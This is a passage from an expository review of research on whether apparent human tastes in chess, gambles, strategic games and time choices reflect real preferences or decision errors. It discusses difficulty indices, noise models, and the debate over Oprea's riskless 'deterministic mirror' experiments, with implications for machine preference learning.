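In either case, a learner using the softmax rule misreads the choice. In the early version of the study, the shallowest winning move in a position was about 30 percentage points more likely to be chosen than the deepest. A preference learner that did not account for difficulty would infer a strong preference for short wins. If the player was satisficing, her choice shows only that the move looked good enough when she considered it, and she may never have examined the others.

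Stopping a search early is another way to make mistakes, and engine designers have long used it to weaken their programs for human opponents. McIlroy-Young, Sen, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested whether it also makes the programs err like people. They limited a strong engine to 1 to 15 moves of search and compared its choices with those of players rated from 1100 to 1900. The versions they report matched 33% to 41% of human moves, and every one matched strong players better than weak ones. The deepest search was usually the best at predicting even weak players' moves. A program trained on human games matched up to 53% of moves without searching. Weak players evidently don't play like a strong engine that stops early, which matters to researchers who use chess to test whether programs can infer people's goals. The mismatch may come from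 the engine's rules for judging the positions where it stops, since people probably judge those positions differently.

### Other aims, the clock and experts

A tablebase identifies the moves that get the best result against a perfect opponent, but real opponents make mistakes, and players take advantage of this. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a grandmaster comments on a position in which the program AlphaZero plays directly for a draw. The grandmaster objects that almost nobody would play that move, because other moves also draw, carry no risk and give White a chance to go wrong. A tablebase would rate all of these moves the same because they all lead to a draw with perfect play.

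*Gambits* (2021) cites a study of over a billion online games in which players took different risks depending on their opponent and the state of the game. A player in a drawn position might play a losing move on purpose if she thinks her opponent will miss the refutation. Anderson and colleagues would count that as a blunder. Salant and Spenkuch largely avoid the problem because the players they study could always force a win, and a trap could not get them a better result. Some players may still prolong a won game for fun, and there is no way to identify them from the records.

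Time pressure is a more serious difficulty. Anderson and colleagues studied its effect in games where each side had three minutes in total, and found that blunders rose sharply only in about the last ten seconds. McIlroy-Young and colleagues excluded the fastest games because players in them often care more about the clock than about the quality of their moves. In half of Salant and Spenkuch's decisions, the player had 22 seconds or less for the rest of the game. A win that needs 47 more moves may then be worth less than one that needs 19, because the player could run out of time first. The slow games are therefore more convincing evidence, and their results pointed the same way. When Salant and Spenkuch repeated their main tests on tournament games, 16 of the 20 estimates had the same sign as in the Lichess data and were statistically significant, and the other four were inconclusive.

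Strong players also make more mistakes in harder positions. On Lichess, players with official titles such as grandmaster made fewer mistakes than others, but the difference was large only when every winning move was deep. When an easy win was available, nearly everyone found it. The gap in these easier positions is small partly because two groups that rarely err cannot differ by many percentage points. More thinking time reduced mistakes for both groups, and titled players benefited more.

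Experts' mistakes are harder to recognise without a tablebase. Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020), in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, studied professionals rated at least 2500 in tournament games with two hours or more per player. They compared the professionals' moves with those of an engine of similar strength, and used a far stronger engine to judge both. In complex positions, the professionals departed from the weaker engine's choices more often, but their play was not systematically worse. They also departed from those choices more often when they moved quickly, and played better, which Strittmatter and colleagues attribute to intuition and experience. A preference learner that treated every departure from such an engine as an error would therefore mistake some of the professionals' skill for noise.

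## Choices between gambles and in simple games

In a chess endgame, a tablebase shows which moves throw away a win. Nobody could compile one for gambles, because people differ in how much they mind risk. Suppose a woman turns down a 50% chance of $50 and takes a sure $20 instead. The gamble pays $5 more on average. She may have misjudged it, or she may have understood it and not wanted to risk going home with nothing. We can't tell from a choice alone whether someone made a mistake unless one option is at least as good as the other in every possible outcome.

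Enke and Shubatt get round this by first measuring difficulty on a question about gambles that does have a right answer.

### Which gamble pays more on average

Enke and Shubatt showed 1,148 people sets of gambles, nearly always in pairs, and asked which would have the highest average payout if a computer ran it many times. A right answer could earn $10, and the gambles themselves never paid anything, so a participant's taste for risk didn't affect which answer she should give. The reward was the same however close the averages were.

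The average error rate across the 2,220 problems was 27%. For the middle half of the problems, it ranged from 14% to 38%. Participants put their own chance of being wrong at only 18% on average. Some might have misread the question and picked the gamble they would rather play, but then they would probably have shown the caution people show in real choices. Instead, when one option was a safe payment, they picked the gamble 52% of the time.

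Enke and Shubatt then checked which of 46 features of the gambles predicted errors. People made more mistakes when the payouts were large, when the gambles had many possible outcomes or involved losses, and when one of the probabilities was itself uncertain. They made fewer when one gamble was at least as good as the other on every ticket. The best predictor was what Enke and Shubatt call excess dissimilarity.

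To calculate it, imagine that the same hundred tickets decide both gambles, numbered so that each gamble's worst payouts fall on the lowest tickets. Take the average difference between the two payouts, ignoring which gamble is ahead, and subtract the gap between the average payouts:

$$\text{excess dissimilarity} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{t=1}^{100}|A_t - B_t| \;-\; |\bar A - \bar B|$$

Here $A_t$ is what gamble A pays on ticket t, and $\bar A$ is its average payout.

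In Enke and Shubatt's example, one gamble pays $20 with an 80% chance and another pays $21 with a 70% chance. Their averages are $16.00 and $14.70, a gap of $1.30. Out of 100 tickets, neither gamble pays on 20, only the $20 gamble pays on 10, and the $21 gamble pays a dollar more on the other 70. Averaged over all 100 tickets, those where the $20 gamble pays more contribute $2.00 to the difference, and those where the $21 gamble pays more contribute $0.70. The average difference is therefore $2.70, and subtracting the $1.30 gap leaves an excess dissimilarity of $1.40.

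A gamble that pays $70 with a 21% chance also averages $14.70, so replacing the $21 gamble with it leaves the gap at $1.30. But the $20 gamble now pays $20 more on 59 tickets, and the $70 gamble pays $50 more on 21. Their advantages are $11.80 and $10.50, and the excess dissimilarity is $21.00. In Enke and Shubatt's fitted index, this increase adds about 12 percentage points to the predicted error rate.

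Excess dissimilarity is twice the smaller of the two advantages, so it is zero when one gamble has no advantage over the other. Someone comparing the $20 and $21 gambles can see that they are much alike, except that the $21 gamble pays a dollar more and has a lower chance of winning. With the $70 gamble, she has to weigh two large advantages that nearly cancel.

The idea that some gambles produce more noise than others predates this index. Hey (1995), in *Experimental investigations of errors in decision making under risk*, pointed out that most new theories of risky choice left no room for error, although real decisions contain a random component, and looked for better explanations of it. Buschena and Zilberman (2000), among others, found that the average difference between payouts predicts noise. Enke and Shubatt subtract the gap because two gambles can differ greatly just because one is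 much better, which makes the choice easy. Shubatt and Yang instead divide the gap by the average difference. This ratio is 0.48 for the $20 and $21 gambles and 0.06 for the $20 and $70 gambles, so the comparison with the $70 gamble is harder by both measures. When Shubatt and Yang tested their ratio on goods whose values they had set themselves, people made more than four times as many errors on the comparisons that were hardest by this measure as on the easiest.

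### From average payouts to ordinary choices

To use the index on ordinary choices, Enke and Shubatt assume only that problems that are harder in one task are also harder in the other. They don't assume that people want the highest average payout or that the two tasks are equally difficult.

They applied the index to about a million decisions in nearly 11,000 problems. Most came from a data set by Peterson and colleagues, in which people faced each problem five times in a row. In one problem, people chose between a sure $25 and a gamble that paid $18 with a 99% chance and $33 otherwise. They chose the gamble 9% of the time. In another, the options were a sure $26 and a gamble that paid $8 with a 75% chance and $52 otherwise, and people chose the gamble 42% of the time. In both problems, the sure payment was about $7 more than the gamble's average payoff. A learner that assumed constant noise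 and risk neutrality would infer that the $7 mattered about seven times as much in the first problem as in the second.

Some of the people who took the gamble on $52 may simply have liked long shots, and Enke and Shubatt picked these problems as illustrations. But the pattern is similar across all the problems. From the easiest to the hardest, the share of choices that went to the gamble with the lower average payout rose by 39 percentage points, and the share of people who changed their answer at least once in five attempts rose by 35 points. Both relationships stayed almost the same when Enke and Shubatt held the gap in average payout fixed.

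The table shows the share of the variation between problems that each measure explains alone. The last column uses the gap in value according to prospect theory, a psychological account of risky choice in which people feel losses more strongly than gains and misjudge probabilities.

| Variation between problems in | Difficulty index | Gap in average payout | Gap in prospect-theory value |
|---|---|---|---|
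| How many people changed their answer | 30% | 2% | 3% |
| How often people went against the fitted prospect theory | 36% | 11% | 20% |
| How unsure people said they were | 24% | 0% | 0% |

The figures for changed answers are the most convincing evidence of error, because someone who gives different answers to the same problem, whatever her tastes, has either made a mistake, not cared which option she got, or varied her answers on purpose. Choices that go against prospect theory are weaker evidence. Enke and Shubatt fitted one set of tastes to everybody, so a person with unusual tastes would seem to make mistakes even when she chose what she wanted.

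They also compared how well different models explained the choice rates. In the simplest model, people want the highest average payout (the expected value) and choose with constant noise. To let noise depend on difficulty, they used a version of the index without the gap, because the choice model already contains it.

| Model | Fitted parameters | Variation in choice rates explained |
|---|---|---|
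| Expected value, constant noise | 1 | 46% |
| Expected value plus curved utility, constant noise | 3 | 56% |
| Prospect theory, constant noise | 6 | 58% |
| Expected value, noise that depends on difficulty | 2 | 60% |
| Prospect theory, noise that depends on difficulty | 7 | 69% |

Adding prospect theory's tastes to the simplest model improves the fit by 12 percentage points, and adding difficulty improves it by 14. Adding both improves it by 23, close to the sum of 26, so tastes and difficulty mostly explain different things. A learner that accounted for difficulty but ignored risk attitudes would also miss a good deal. The parameter counts make the difficulty model look somewhat simpler than it is, because they omit the difficulty index's coefficients, though these come from the questions about average payouts and not from the choices.

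All these figures come from the 2023 version of the study, which Enke listed in 2026 as under revision for the journal *Econometrica*. Shubatt, summarizing the later version, still reports that difficulty explains more of the estimated errors than closeness in value does, and that accounting for difficulty improves the fit substantially.

### Risk aversion that comes from noise

Noisy choices can make a person who cares only about average payouts look cautious with good gambles and risk-seeking with bad ones. Suppose a narrow gamble gives her an even chance of $32 or $18, and a wide one gives her an even chance of $50 or nothing. Both average $25. Her precision, β, is 0.4 with the narrow gamble but 0.1 with the wide one, because the wide one is harder to compare with a sure sum. A learner uses a β of 0.4 for both.

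| Alternative | She takes the narrow gamble | She takes the wide gamble | Learner's value for the wide gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure $20 | 88% of the time | 62% | $21.25 |
| Sure $30 | 12% of the time | 38% | $28.75 |

She values the wide gamble at $25 whichever safe payment she is offered. When the safe payment is $20, her log-odds of taking the gamble are 0.1 × 5, or 0.5. The learner divides this by 0.4, estimates that she values the gamble at only $1.25 more than the safe payment, or $21.25, and infers that she dislikes risk. When the safe payment is $30, the same calculation gives $1.25 less than the safe payment, or $28.75, and the learner infers that she likes risk.

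Enke and Shubatt found this pattern in real choices. They fitted a standard formula, in which a payout of x is worth $x^\alpha$ to the chooser, to choices in 2,678 problems that had a safe payment and no losses. The chooser dislikes risk if α is below 1 and likes it if α is above 1. In problems where the gamble's average payout was higher than the safe payment, the estimate of α was 0.77, which makes an even chance of $100 worth about $41 for sure. Where the average was lower, the estimate was 1.04, which makes the same chance worth about $51.

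A stable attitude to risk should give roughly the same α in both sets of problems. The estimates are not equally far from 1, so people may also have some real dislike of risk, which Enke and Shubatt do not deny. But they point out that most experiments use gambles whose average payoff is at least as high as the safe payment, which is where noise looks like caution. They suspect this makes published estimates of people's aversion to small risks too high. Much of the bias would cancel in an experiment that used good and bad gambles equally often, but a preference learner rarely gets to pick which choices people face.

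Prospect theory is another possible explanation. If people treat the safe payment as their starting point, they see a gamble's payouts as gains and losses relative to it, and the theory predicts a similar pattern. Enke and Shubatt give three reasons to doubt this explanation. The theory fits their data better when the starting point is zero, the pattern also appears when neither option is safe, and estimated precision is more than twice as high for gambles with little spread as for gambles with a lot of spread.

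Noise could also explain part of a well-known finding that people become more cautious as the stakes grow. Larger payouts brought choice rates closer to 50–50, so people took the gamble less often when it was the better bet, which looks like greater caution. But they also took it more often when it was the worse bet, which greater caution would not explain.

*Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) shows that a learner using standard utility formulas cannot fix these problems just by estimating each person's noise and taste for risk. For some choices between a safe and a risky option, these formulas predict that the more risk-averse of two people will take the risk more often, however much their noise levels differ.

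The formula $x^\alpha$ can produce such a reversal even when both people are equally noisy. Take a choice between a sure $20 and an even chance of $40 or $5, with a β of 10. A lower α means more caution, and the formula predicts that people will take the gamble 53% of the time if α is 0.7 and 13% of the time if α is 0.5. But if α is 0.1, the prediction rises to 40%. As α approaches zero, all payouts become nearly equal in value to the chooser, so the formula predicts that she will pick almost at random. A learner could then mistake a very cautious person for a moderately cautious one. *Risk Aversion Reversals* recommends replacing the standard formulas with ones that avoid this reversal.

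### Whether people avoid complicated gambles

Some economists think that people dislike gambles for being complicated, which they call complexity aversion. In a model by Puri, for instance, each additional outcome lowers a gamble's value. Such a dislike would make people choose a complicated gamble less often, whatever the alternative.

In their 2023 version, Enke and Shubatt found no sign of complexity aversion in 6,501 problems with a safe payment. People chose complicated gambles less often than simple ones when the gamble was the better bet, and more often when it was the worse bet. An experimenter who used only good gambles would have seen only the first effect and might have called it complexity aversion. In the later version, however, Shubatt reports that complexity aversion explains part of the data, though less than noise does.

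Other experiments point more clearly to people avoiding complexity. *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (Principi, 2026) cites work by de Clippel and colleagues in which people were cautious about complex options and undervalued them, as if being unable to work out their value were itself a risk. A preference learner would need to distinguish a taste for simplicity from a sensible response to one's own limits. Someone who avoids a complicated pension because she cannot tell whether it is good may want it once an adviser has explained it.

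In *Testing Models of Complexity Aversion*, Georgalos and Nabil (2025) reanalysed an experiment using the number of outcomes as their measure of complexity. They compared models that penalise complexity with one in which people use a set of rules of thumb. For most participants, the rules-of-thumb model was best at both fitting their choices and predicting new ones. If this is right, neither extra noise nor a general dislike of complexity fully describes what people do. For example, someone who compares only the worst outcomes will make the same mistake every time she sees the same pair of gambles.

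Principi proposes a measure of complexity that applies to a single gamble. It starts from the idea that a sure payment is as simple as an option can be. A gamble is complex if no single amount represents it well:

$$C(p) = \min_x \sum_y p(y)\,|x - y|$$

Here p(y) is the probability of payout y, and x is the single amount that comes closest, on average, to what the gamble pays. This formula is for money, but Principi also allows other measures of how different two outcomes seem to a person.

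Counting outcomes and Principi's measure rank the complexity of three gambles differently: a fair coin toss to win or lose $100, a fair coin toss to win or lose one cent, and a gamble with a hundred equally likely payouts between a loss of 50 cents and a gain of 50 cents. Counting outcomes makes the gamble with a hundred payouts the most complex by far and treats the two coin tosses as equal. Principi's measure gives $100 for the large coin toss, about 25 cents for the gamble with a hundred payouts and one cent for the small coin toss. This ranking makes sense if complexity means that a gamble is hard to sum up in one figure. But the average payout of the large coin toss is obviously zero, so the measure doesn't match every kind of difficulty that leads to errors.

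In Principi's model of choice, a person values a gamble at its expected utility minus λ times its complexity. Suppose her utility is the amount of money, and λ is 0.2. An even chance of $50 has an average of $25 and a complexity of $25, so it is worth $20 to her. This would count as risk aversion in a standard analysis, and Principi describes complexity aversion as a "cognitive component of risk aversion". λ cannot be too large, because at 1.2 she would prefer an even chance of $50 to an even chance of $100, which hardly anyone would.

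When payouts are money, Principi's measure is a standard measure of their spread, which risk-averse people dislike. Enke and Shubatt's index for single gambles likewise depends most on variance. So the feature that makes a gamble hard to judge may also be a reason not to want it.

### Noise that varies between games

Gambles depend only on chance, but many decisions also depend on what someone else will do. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) studied games in which two players each choose one of two options without seeing the other's choice. A table shows what each player earns for every combination of choices. The study covered 2,416 games and 93,460 decisions by 4,673 people, who got no feedback between games.

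Suppose a player earns these points in two such games:

| | Other player picks C | Other player picks D |
|---|---|---|
| Easy game, option A | 22 | 30 |
| Easy game, option B | 19 | 27 |
| Hard game, option A | 45 | 7 |
| Hard game, option B | 10 | 36 |

If she thinks the other player is equally likely to pick C or D, option A earns 26 points on average and option B earns 23 in both games, so a constant-noise model predicts the same error rate for both. In the easy game, though, she can see that A is better by 3 points whatever the other player does. In the hard game, A is better by 35 points if the other player picks C, and B is better by 29 if the other player picks D, so she has to think about what the other player will do and weigh two large advantages.

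Zhu and colleagues scored models on a scale where guessing at random gets 0% and a neural network that predicts choices directly from the payoff table gets 100%. The Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is the best reply to the other's, scored 22%. A model in which each player assumes the other chooses at random, with risk aversion and softmax noise added, scored 82%. Its settings were the same for every game.

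A second neural network then set the precision for each game from its payoffs, and could also vary how much noise a player expects in the other player's choices. When both kinds of noise could vary and each player thought two steps ahead in every game, the model scored 96%. Letting the number of steps vary as well raised this only to 97%. Variation in the players' own noise mattered more than variation in the noise they expected from others.

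The network could set β for every game, but Zhu and colleagues tested it on games it had not seen, so it could not rely on memorising how people had played each one. They also looked for features of the payoffs that predicted the network's estimates of β. Precision was lower in games that required more steps of reasoning and in games with larger tradeoffs between the options. They measured these tradeoffs with a version of excess dissimilarity.

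In a follow-up with 500 new games and 1,008 new participants, people's choices again responded less to the gap in value in games that the resulting index rated as complex. People also took longer over those games and felt less sure of their answers. These links were weak. The correlations were 0.23 for time and 0.24 for uncertainty, so the index explains only about a twentieth of the variation in either. The stakes were also tiny, since points were worth a cent each and only one of 20 games counted. Choosing the better option in either game in the table would have earned a player about 0.15 cents on average. Many errors may therefore come from people not trying very hard, and they may have tried least in games that looked tedious.

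Zhu and colleagues inferred difficulty from the same choices they wanted to explain, whereas Enke and Shubatt measured it on questions with right answers. Zhu and colleagues' model assumes that players care only about their own points, yet the features that predicted noise include how unequal the two players' payoffs are. If a player gives up 2 points to avoid leaving the other with almost nothing, the model could treat her generosity as noise.

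### When a feature changes both difficulty and taste

Unequal payoffs in games and spread in gambles raise the same problem, because either could affect how well people choose as well as what they want. Comparing good and bad gambles can help a learner to separate the two. Suppose a feature lowers a person's precision to β and also makes a gamble worth t dollars less to her than its average payout. If the average exceeds the safe payment by g, then

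$$\log\frac{P(\text{gamble})}{P(\text{safe})} = \beta\,(g - t)$$

Suppose she takes the gamble 60% of the time when it is better by $5, and 25% of the time when it is worse by $5. The log-odds are 0.41 and −1.10. Subtracting the second from the first cancels t and leaves 10β, so β is 0.15. Adding them cancels g and leaves −2βt, so t is about $2.30. If the learner had seen only her choices on the good gamble, it could have explained the 60% by low precision, distaste, or any mixture of the two.

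The calculation works only if the distaste and the noise are the same for both gambles. It also counts anything that lowers a gamble's appeal as distaste, including an expectation that complicated gambles are bad deals. Enke and Shubatt found some evidence that people rely on expectations. Changing participants' beliefs about which option was likely to be better affected their choices more in the more difficult problems. The difference was significant at the 5% level with an index based on how unsure people felt, but only at the 10% level with the index based on errors.

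Differences in taste between people also complicate the results. In the formula $x^\alpha$, a person prefers the $20 gamble to the $21 gamble unless α is above 2.7, an extreme liking for risk. She prefers the $20 gamble to the $70 gamble only if α is below about 1.07. A group of people with slightly different attitudes to risk would therefore agree about the $21 gamble and split over the $70 gamble, even if none of them made a mistake. Si raised the same objection about snacks. The objection weakens any argument based on choice rates that come closer to 50–50 as excess dissimilarity grows, but differences in taste do not explain why individuals change their answers more often, or why people make more errors when they only have to say which gamble has the higher average.

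Enke and Shubatt also cite people's confidence as support for their assumption. After each ordinary choice in their own experiment, participants said how certain they were that they had picked the option they preferred. They were less certain where the index predicted more errors, with a correlation of 0.49 between the index and their uncertainty. But *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) found that people often report low confidence because they are unsure whether the gamble will turn out well or because they are nearly indifferent between the options. A gamble with a wide spread of payoffs could therefore lower confidence even if the person knew which option she wanted.

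People may also change their answers on purpose, and Enke and Shubatt do not rule this out. Manghi and colleagues traced such changes to conflicts between the gambles' most noticeable features, and they may disagree with Enke and Shubatt less about the facts than about how to interpret them. When one gamble offers a better top prize and the other a better chance of winning something, excess dissimilarity also tends to be high. Enke and Shubatt treat this conflict as a reason why people err, while Manghi and colleagues treat it as a reason why people deliberately mix their choices.

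The question about average payouts gives people a goal, so it leaves out one source of difficulty in ordinary choices, which is deciding how much they mind risk. Someone offered a sure $50 or an even chance of $102 can easily see that the gamble pays a dollar more on average, but may still take a long time to choose. If the problems that are hard for this reason differ from those that are hard to calculate, the index will rank the problems in the wrong order.

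A better test would change how hard a choice is without changing the gambles. Wendle (2025), in *Complexity and Choice under Risk*, does this by stating payouts in tokens and varying how many tokens are worth a dollar. The same gamble, with the same dollar payouts and probabilities, can then appear in an easy version and a hard one. Participants found the choices more or less complex depending on the exchange rate. A taste for long shots or a dislike of variable payouts would apply equally to both versions, so neither could explain a difference in choices between them, although a dislike of arithmetic could.

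## Experiments on whether apparent tastes are errors

Besides stating payouts in tokens, as Wendle did, experimenters have rearranged the list of choices, given people something else to think about while they choose, or removed the risk from a gamble while keeping the sums. These changes affect errors and tastes differently. A dislike of risk should persist when the list is rearranged or people are distracted, but disappear when the risk is removed.

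### Lists that make errors look like caution or boldness

Several experiments have found that people with higher cognitive ability take more risks. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Risk aversion relates to cognitive ability*, suspected that these people just make fewer errors. The difference matters for advice as well as theory, because clearer information could help people with low scores if they avoid shares by mistake, but there is little reason to change their minds if they dislike risk.

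The test used two lists of ten choices. In each row, the participant picks one of two gambles, and a coin toss decides what it pays. The safer gamble pays 30 or 50 Danish crowns throughout the first list, and 25 or 45 throughout the second. The riskier gamble pays either 5 crowns or a top prize that grows from row to row:

| Row | Top prize, first list | Top prize, second list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 |
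| 2 | 70 | 50 |
| 3 | 80 | 55 |
| 4 | 90 | 60 |
| 5 | 100 | 65 |
| 6 | 110 | 70 |
| 7 | 120 | 75 |
| 8 | 140 | 95 |
| 9 | 170 | 135 |
| 10 | 220 | 215 |

Suppose a participant mildly dislikes risk, so that a payout of x is worth $x^{0.75}$ to her. This is close to the average taste Andersson and colleagues estimated. If she makes no errors, she chooses the safer gamble in the first three rows of the first list and the first six rows of the second.

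Suppose her attention wanders and she picks at random in 40% of the rows. In the first list, she prefers the riskier gamble in seven of the ten rows, so most of her errors are safe choices. She makes 3.8 safe choices on average instead of 3 and looks more cautious than she is. In the second list, she prefers the safer gamble in six of the ten rows, so her average falls from 6 to 5.6 and she looks bolder than she is.

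If ability is related to taste, high scorers should make fewer safe choices in both lists. If it is related only to errors, they should make fewer in the first list and more in the second.

Statistics Denmark invited a random sample of Danish adults to take part online. In the 2013 version of the study, 2,334 people completed the first experiment and 1,396 returned a year later for the second. Participants also had ten minutes to solve 20 puzzles that involved completing a pattern of symbols. Andersson and colleagues left out people who chose the same side in every row, though including them made little difference.

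High scorers made fewer safe choices in the first list (correlation −0.07) and more in the second (0.11). Both correlations are small but statistically significant. The reversal also appears among the 905 people who took part in both experiments and switched sides at least once in each, so a taste for risk cannot explain why high scorers were bolder in one list and more cautious in the other.

The lists can't show what kind of error people made. Someone who chooses at random tends towards five safe choices, and so does someone who always switches near the middle of a list, regardless of its contents. Using more lists wouldn't remove either bias unless errors looked like caution on some lists and boldness on others.

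Andersson and colleagues also fitted a choice model to both lists together. When they assumed everyone's choices were equally noisy, people with higher ability seemed slightly less averse to risk, though this was significant only at the 10% level. When they let noise vary with ability, higher ability went with less noise, and its link to risk aversion was no longer significant. A small difference in taste could still exist, but there is no longer much evidence for it.

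Other differences in taste remained when the model let noise vary between people. The finding that extraverts were more willing to take risks barely changed. Older people also proved more willing to take risks once the model allowed for their noisier choices, which had hidden this difference. A preference learner that assumes everyone chooses with the same precision can therefore miss real differences in taste as well as infer false ones.

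### Choosing with less room to think

People who differ in ability may differ in many other ways, so a cleaner test compares the same person with more and less capacity to think. In *Taxing Cognitive Capacities Reduces Choice Consistency Rather Than Preference*, Olschewski, Rieskamp and Scheibehenne (2018) had the same people make choices with and without also doing an n-back task, in which they followed a stream of items and reported whenever one matched the item a set number of steps earlier.

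Suppose an undistracted person chooses $30 in a month over $20 today 90% of the time, and $20 today over $21 in a month 90% of the time. If doing a second task at the same time makes her more impatient, she should choose the $20 more often in both cases. If it only makes her choices noisier, both figures might fall to 75%, and she would seem less patient in the first choice and more patient in the second.

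Olschewski and colleagues ran three experiments on cognitive load, using choices between gambles, choices between earlier and later payments, and games against other players. They fitted a model in which load could change both preferences and consistency. In all three experiments, load mainly made people less consistent and had less effect on their estimated preferences.

Other experiments on gambles have produced conflicting results on whether mental load makes people more cautious, bolder or neither. Judging by the Danish lists, this may be because load adds noise, which would make its apparent effect on caution depend on which gambles the experimenter offers.

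These results mean that a preference learner that measures someone's precision when she is rested will overestimate it when she is distracted, even if the options are identical. Its estimates of her preferences should carry over better. But comparing the two conditions cannot reveal an error that she makes in both. If she misunderstands compound interest even with her full attention, the estimate of her patience will be wrong with or without the second task.

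### Gambles without the risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, looked for errors that people make even when nothing distracts them. Participants saw descriptions of 100 boxes, such as 90 containing $25 each and 10 empty. In the gamble, the computer opened one box at random and paid what was inside. In the riskless copy, which Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, it opened all the boxes, added up the money and divided by 100. In this example the copy paid $22.50 for certain, so anyone who valued it at any other amount was making a mistake.

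In the main experiment, 184 participants valued 12 gambles and 12 copies. To measure each value, Oprea used a list of choices between the boxes and a sum of money that rose by a dollar per row, and looked for the row where the participant switched to the money.

With real gambles, people usually pay more than $2.50 for a 10% chance of $25 and less than $22.50 for a 90% chance. They also tend to exaggerate small chances of a loss and play down large ones. Prospect theory attributes these patterns to how people weigh probabilities, but the patterns were almost the same in the riskless copies, which involved no probabilities. On average, the distortions were 97% as strong in the copies as in the gambles.

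Participants also seemed loss-averse when they couldn't lose money. In one task, a coin toss decided whether they lost $10 or won a larger amount, and Oprea looked for the smallest win that would make them accept. People typically wanted a win of well over $10. The riskless copy paid the average of the two amounts, so a win of $16 and a loss of $10 gave a certain gain of $3, yet many people chose to get nothing instead of accepting offers like this. Apparent loss aversion was about 80% as strong in the riskless copy as in the gambles.

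People who made larger errors with the copies also valued the gambles less accurately, with a correlation of 0.62. If a taste for or against risk caused the distortions, they would appear with the gambles but not with the copies. Only 14% of people showed this pattern. For 59%, the distortions appeared with the copies and were no stronger with the gambles.

The distortions changed little when the tasks used four boxes instead of 100, which made the sums easier. Oprea suggests that people avoid the effort of setting up the problem and settle for a rough impression of the value. When students did the same tasks for five times the reward, the distortions shrank in both versions, so some of the distortion probably came from people saving effort.

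In another version, people stated a value directly instead of working down a list. This changed their valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did, and in nearly the same way for gambles and copies. A learner that takes valuations as direct reports of taste would infer different tastes depending on which method was used.

### Whether people understood the copies

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity: Comment*, argue that Oprea's result came from participants' confusion, such as mistaking a riskless copy for a gamble. A participant who makes that mistake will value the copy like a gamble, so her answer doesn't show whether people make errors in valuing real gambles. Before making their choices, participants had answered questions about how the gambles and copies paid, and 75% of them had made at least one mistake. The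 other 25% mostly valued the copies correctly and still valued the gambles as prospect theory predicts.

Simonsohn's post on the blog Data Colada gives further evidence that participants in Oprea's experiments were confused. Of these participants, 21% made mistakes such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 more than a 90% chance of it, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Even among those who had answered every question correctly, the figure was 12.4%.

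Careless answers can also look like prospect theory. Suppose a list of sums runs from $0 to $25, and a participant picks a row at random one time in five but otherwise values a riskless copy correctly. Her random answers average $12.50, which raises her average value for the $2.50 copy to $4.50 and lowers it for the $22.50 copy to $20.50. If she is equally careless with gambles, her carelessness will also help create a correlation between how participants value gambles and how they value riskless copies.

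In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea points out that the critics' main result depends on using medians. Among participants who made no mistakes on the questions, average values for the copies were still distorted in every task. About three-quarters of their errors were in the direction prospect theory predicts, and the correlation between gambles and copies was about as strong as before.

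The reply also disputes that 75% of participants were confused when the experiment began. The questions were meant as training, and participants had to correct each mistake before going on. The share who made mistakes about how the copies paid fell by more than half between the first question and the last. Three of the questions could reveal whether a participant had mistaken a copy for a gamble, and only 10% gave answers suggesting that mistake on all three.

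The averages and medians can both be right, because if most people value a copy correctly, a few large mistakes will distort the average but leave the median correct, as in the example of the careless participant. So the typical person among those who had answered all the questions correctly probably did not distort the copies. The direction of the errors is weaker evidence than it seems, because random answers would also fall on the predicted side about 90% of the time for a 10% or 90% problem, and about 75% of the time for a 25% or 75% problem.

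Choices between two options avoid part of this problem, because random answers move the results towards 50% rather than towards the middle of a list of sums. According to Data Colada, a 2025 experiment of this kind by Wu found that people took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones, but treated the riskless copies of both alike. Oprea cites an earlier experiment by Vieider in which choices between gambles and choices between their riskless copies were nearly identical.

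Bernheim and colleagues ran the most extensive test so far, with more than 4,000 participants. In their basic task, people chose between a sum of money and a chance of $30. Riskless copies of these choices replaced the chance with a multiplication, so 80% of $30 meant a certain $24. In half the choices, the plain sum was a dollar more than the gamble's average payout or the copy's value, and in the other half it was a dollar less. Someone who cared only about average payouts would therefore take the plain sum half the time, even if they made random errors.

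The table shows how often people took the plain sum under different conditions. For the last two rows, the experimenters described the copies much as Oprea had.

| Condition | Real gambles | Riskless copies |
|---|---|---|
| Participants simply chose | 76% | 64% |
| They first wrote down what each option could pay | 74% | 55% |
| Oprea's format | 78% | 60% |
| Oprea's format, with reminders that the copies had no risk | 76% | 53% |

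Making the task clearer removed most of the apparent caution with the riskless copies but hardly any of the caution with gambles. What participants wrote helps explain this. In 12% of the riskless choices, they described at least one option as if it were risky, and in those choices they took the plain sum 71% of the time, compared with 53% in the rest.

In the experiment that Bernheim and colleagues ran in Oprea's format, people who made no mistakes on the training questions took the plain sum 81% of the time with gambles, compared with 75% for people who made mistakes. With the copies, the figures were 49% and 58%. Oprea had argued that such mistakes mostly identify people who put in little effort, and in the original data these people had valued gambles in a more distorted way too. But lack of effort would not explain why the people who understood the questions were more cautious only when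 there was a real risk.

The calculations were hard enough that, even with the reminders, participants chose the smaller amount in 27% of the riskless choices. But these errors no longer favoured the plain sum much, so they did not look like a taste for it. A model with symmetric noise would predict roughly this result for the riskless copies, but it cannot explain why people chose the plain sum three-quarters of the time when the risk was real.

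The results don't settle the whole dispute. Bernheim and colleagues tested the common ratio effect (a tendency to take more risk when every chance of winning shrinks by the same factor) and caution over small stakes. They did not test whether people exaggerate small chances when valuing a gamble or fear losses that cannot happen.

### When people know they are unsure

People who find a problem hard may also rely on a default. The participant who answered at random one time in five valued the $2.50 copy at $4.50 on average. Another participant might never answer at random but be so unsure of her assessment that she gives it a weight of 0.8 and gives a default of 50% a weight of 0.2. She would treat 10% as 18% and value the $2.50 copy at $4.50 every time. She would treat 90% as 82% and value the other copy at $20.50.

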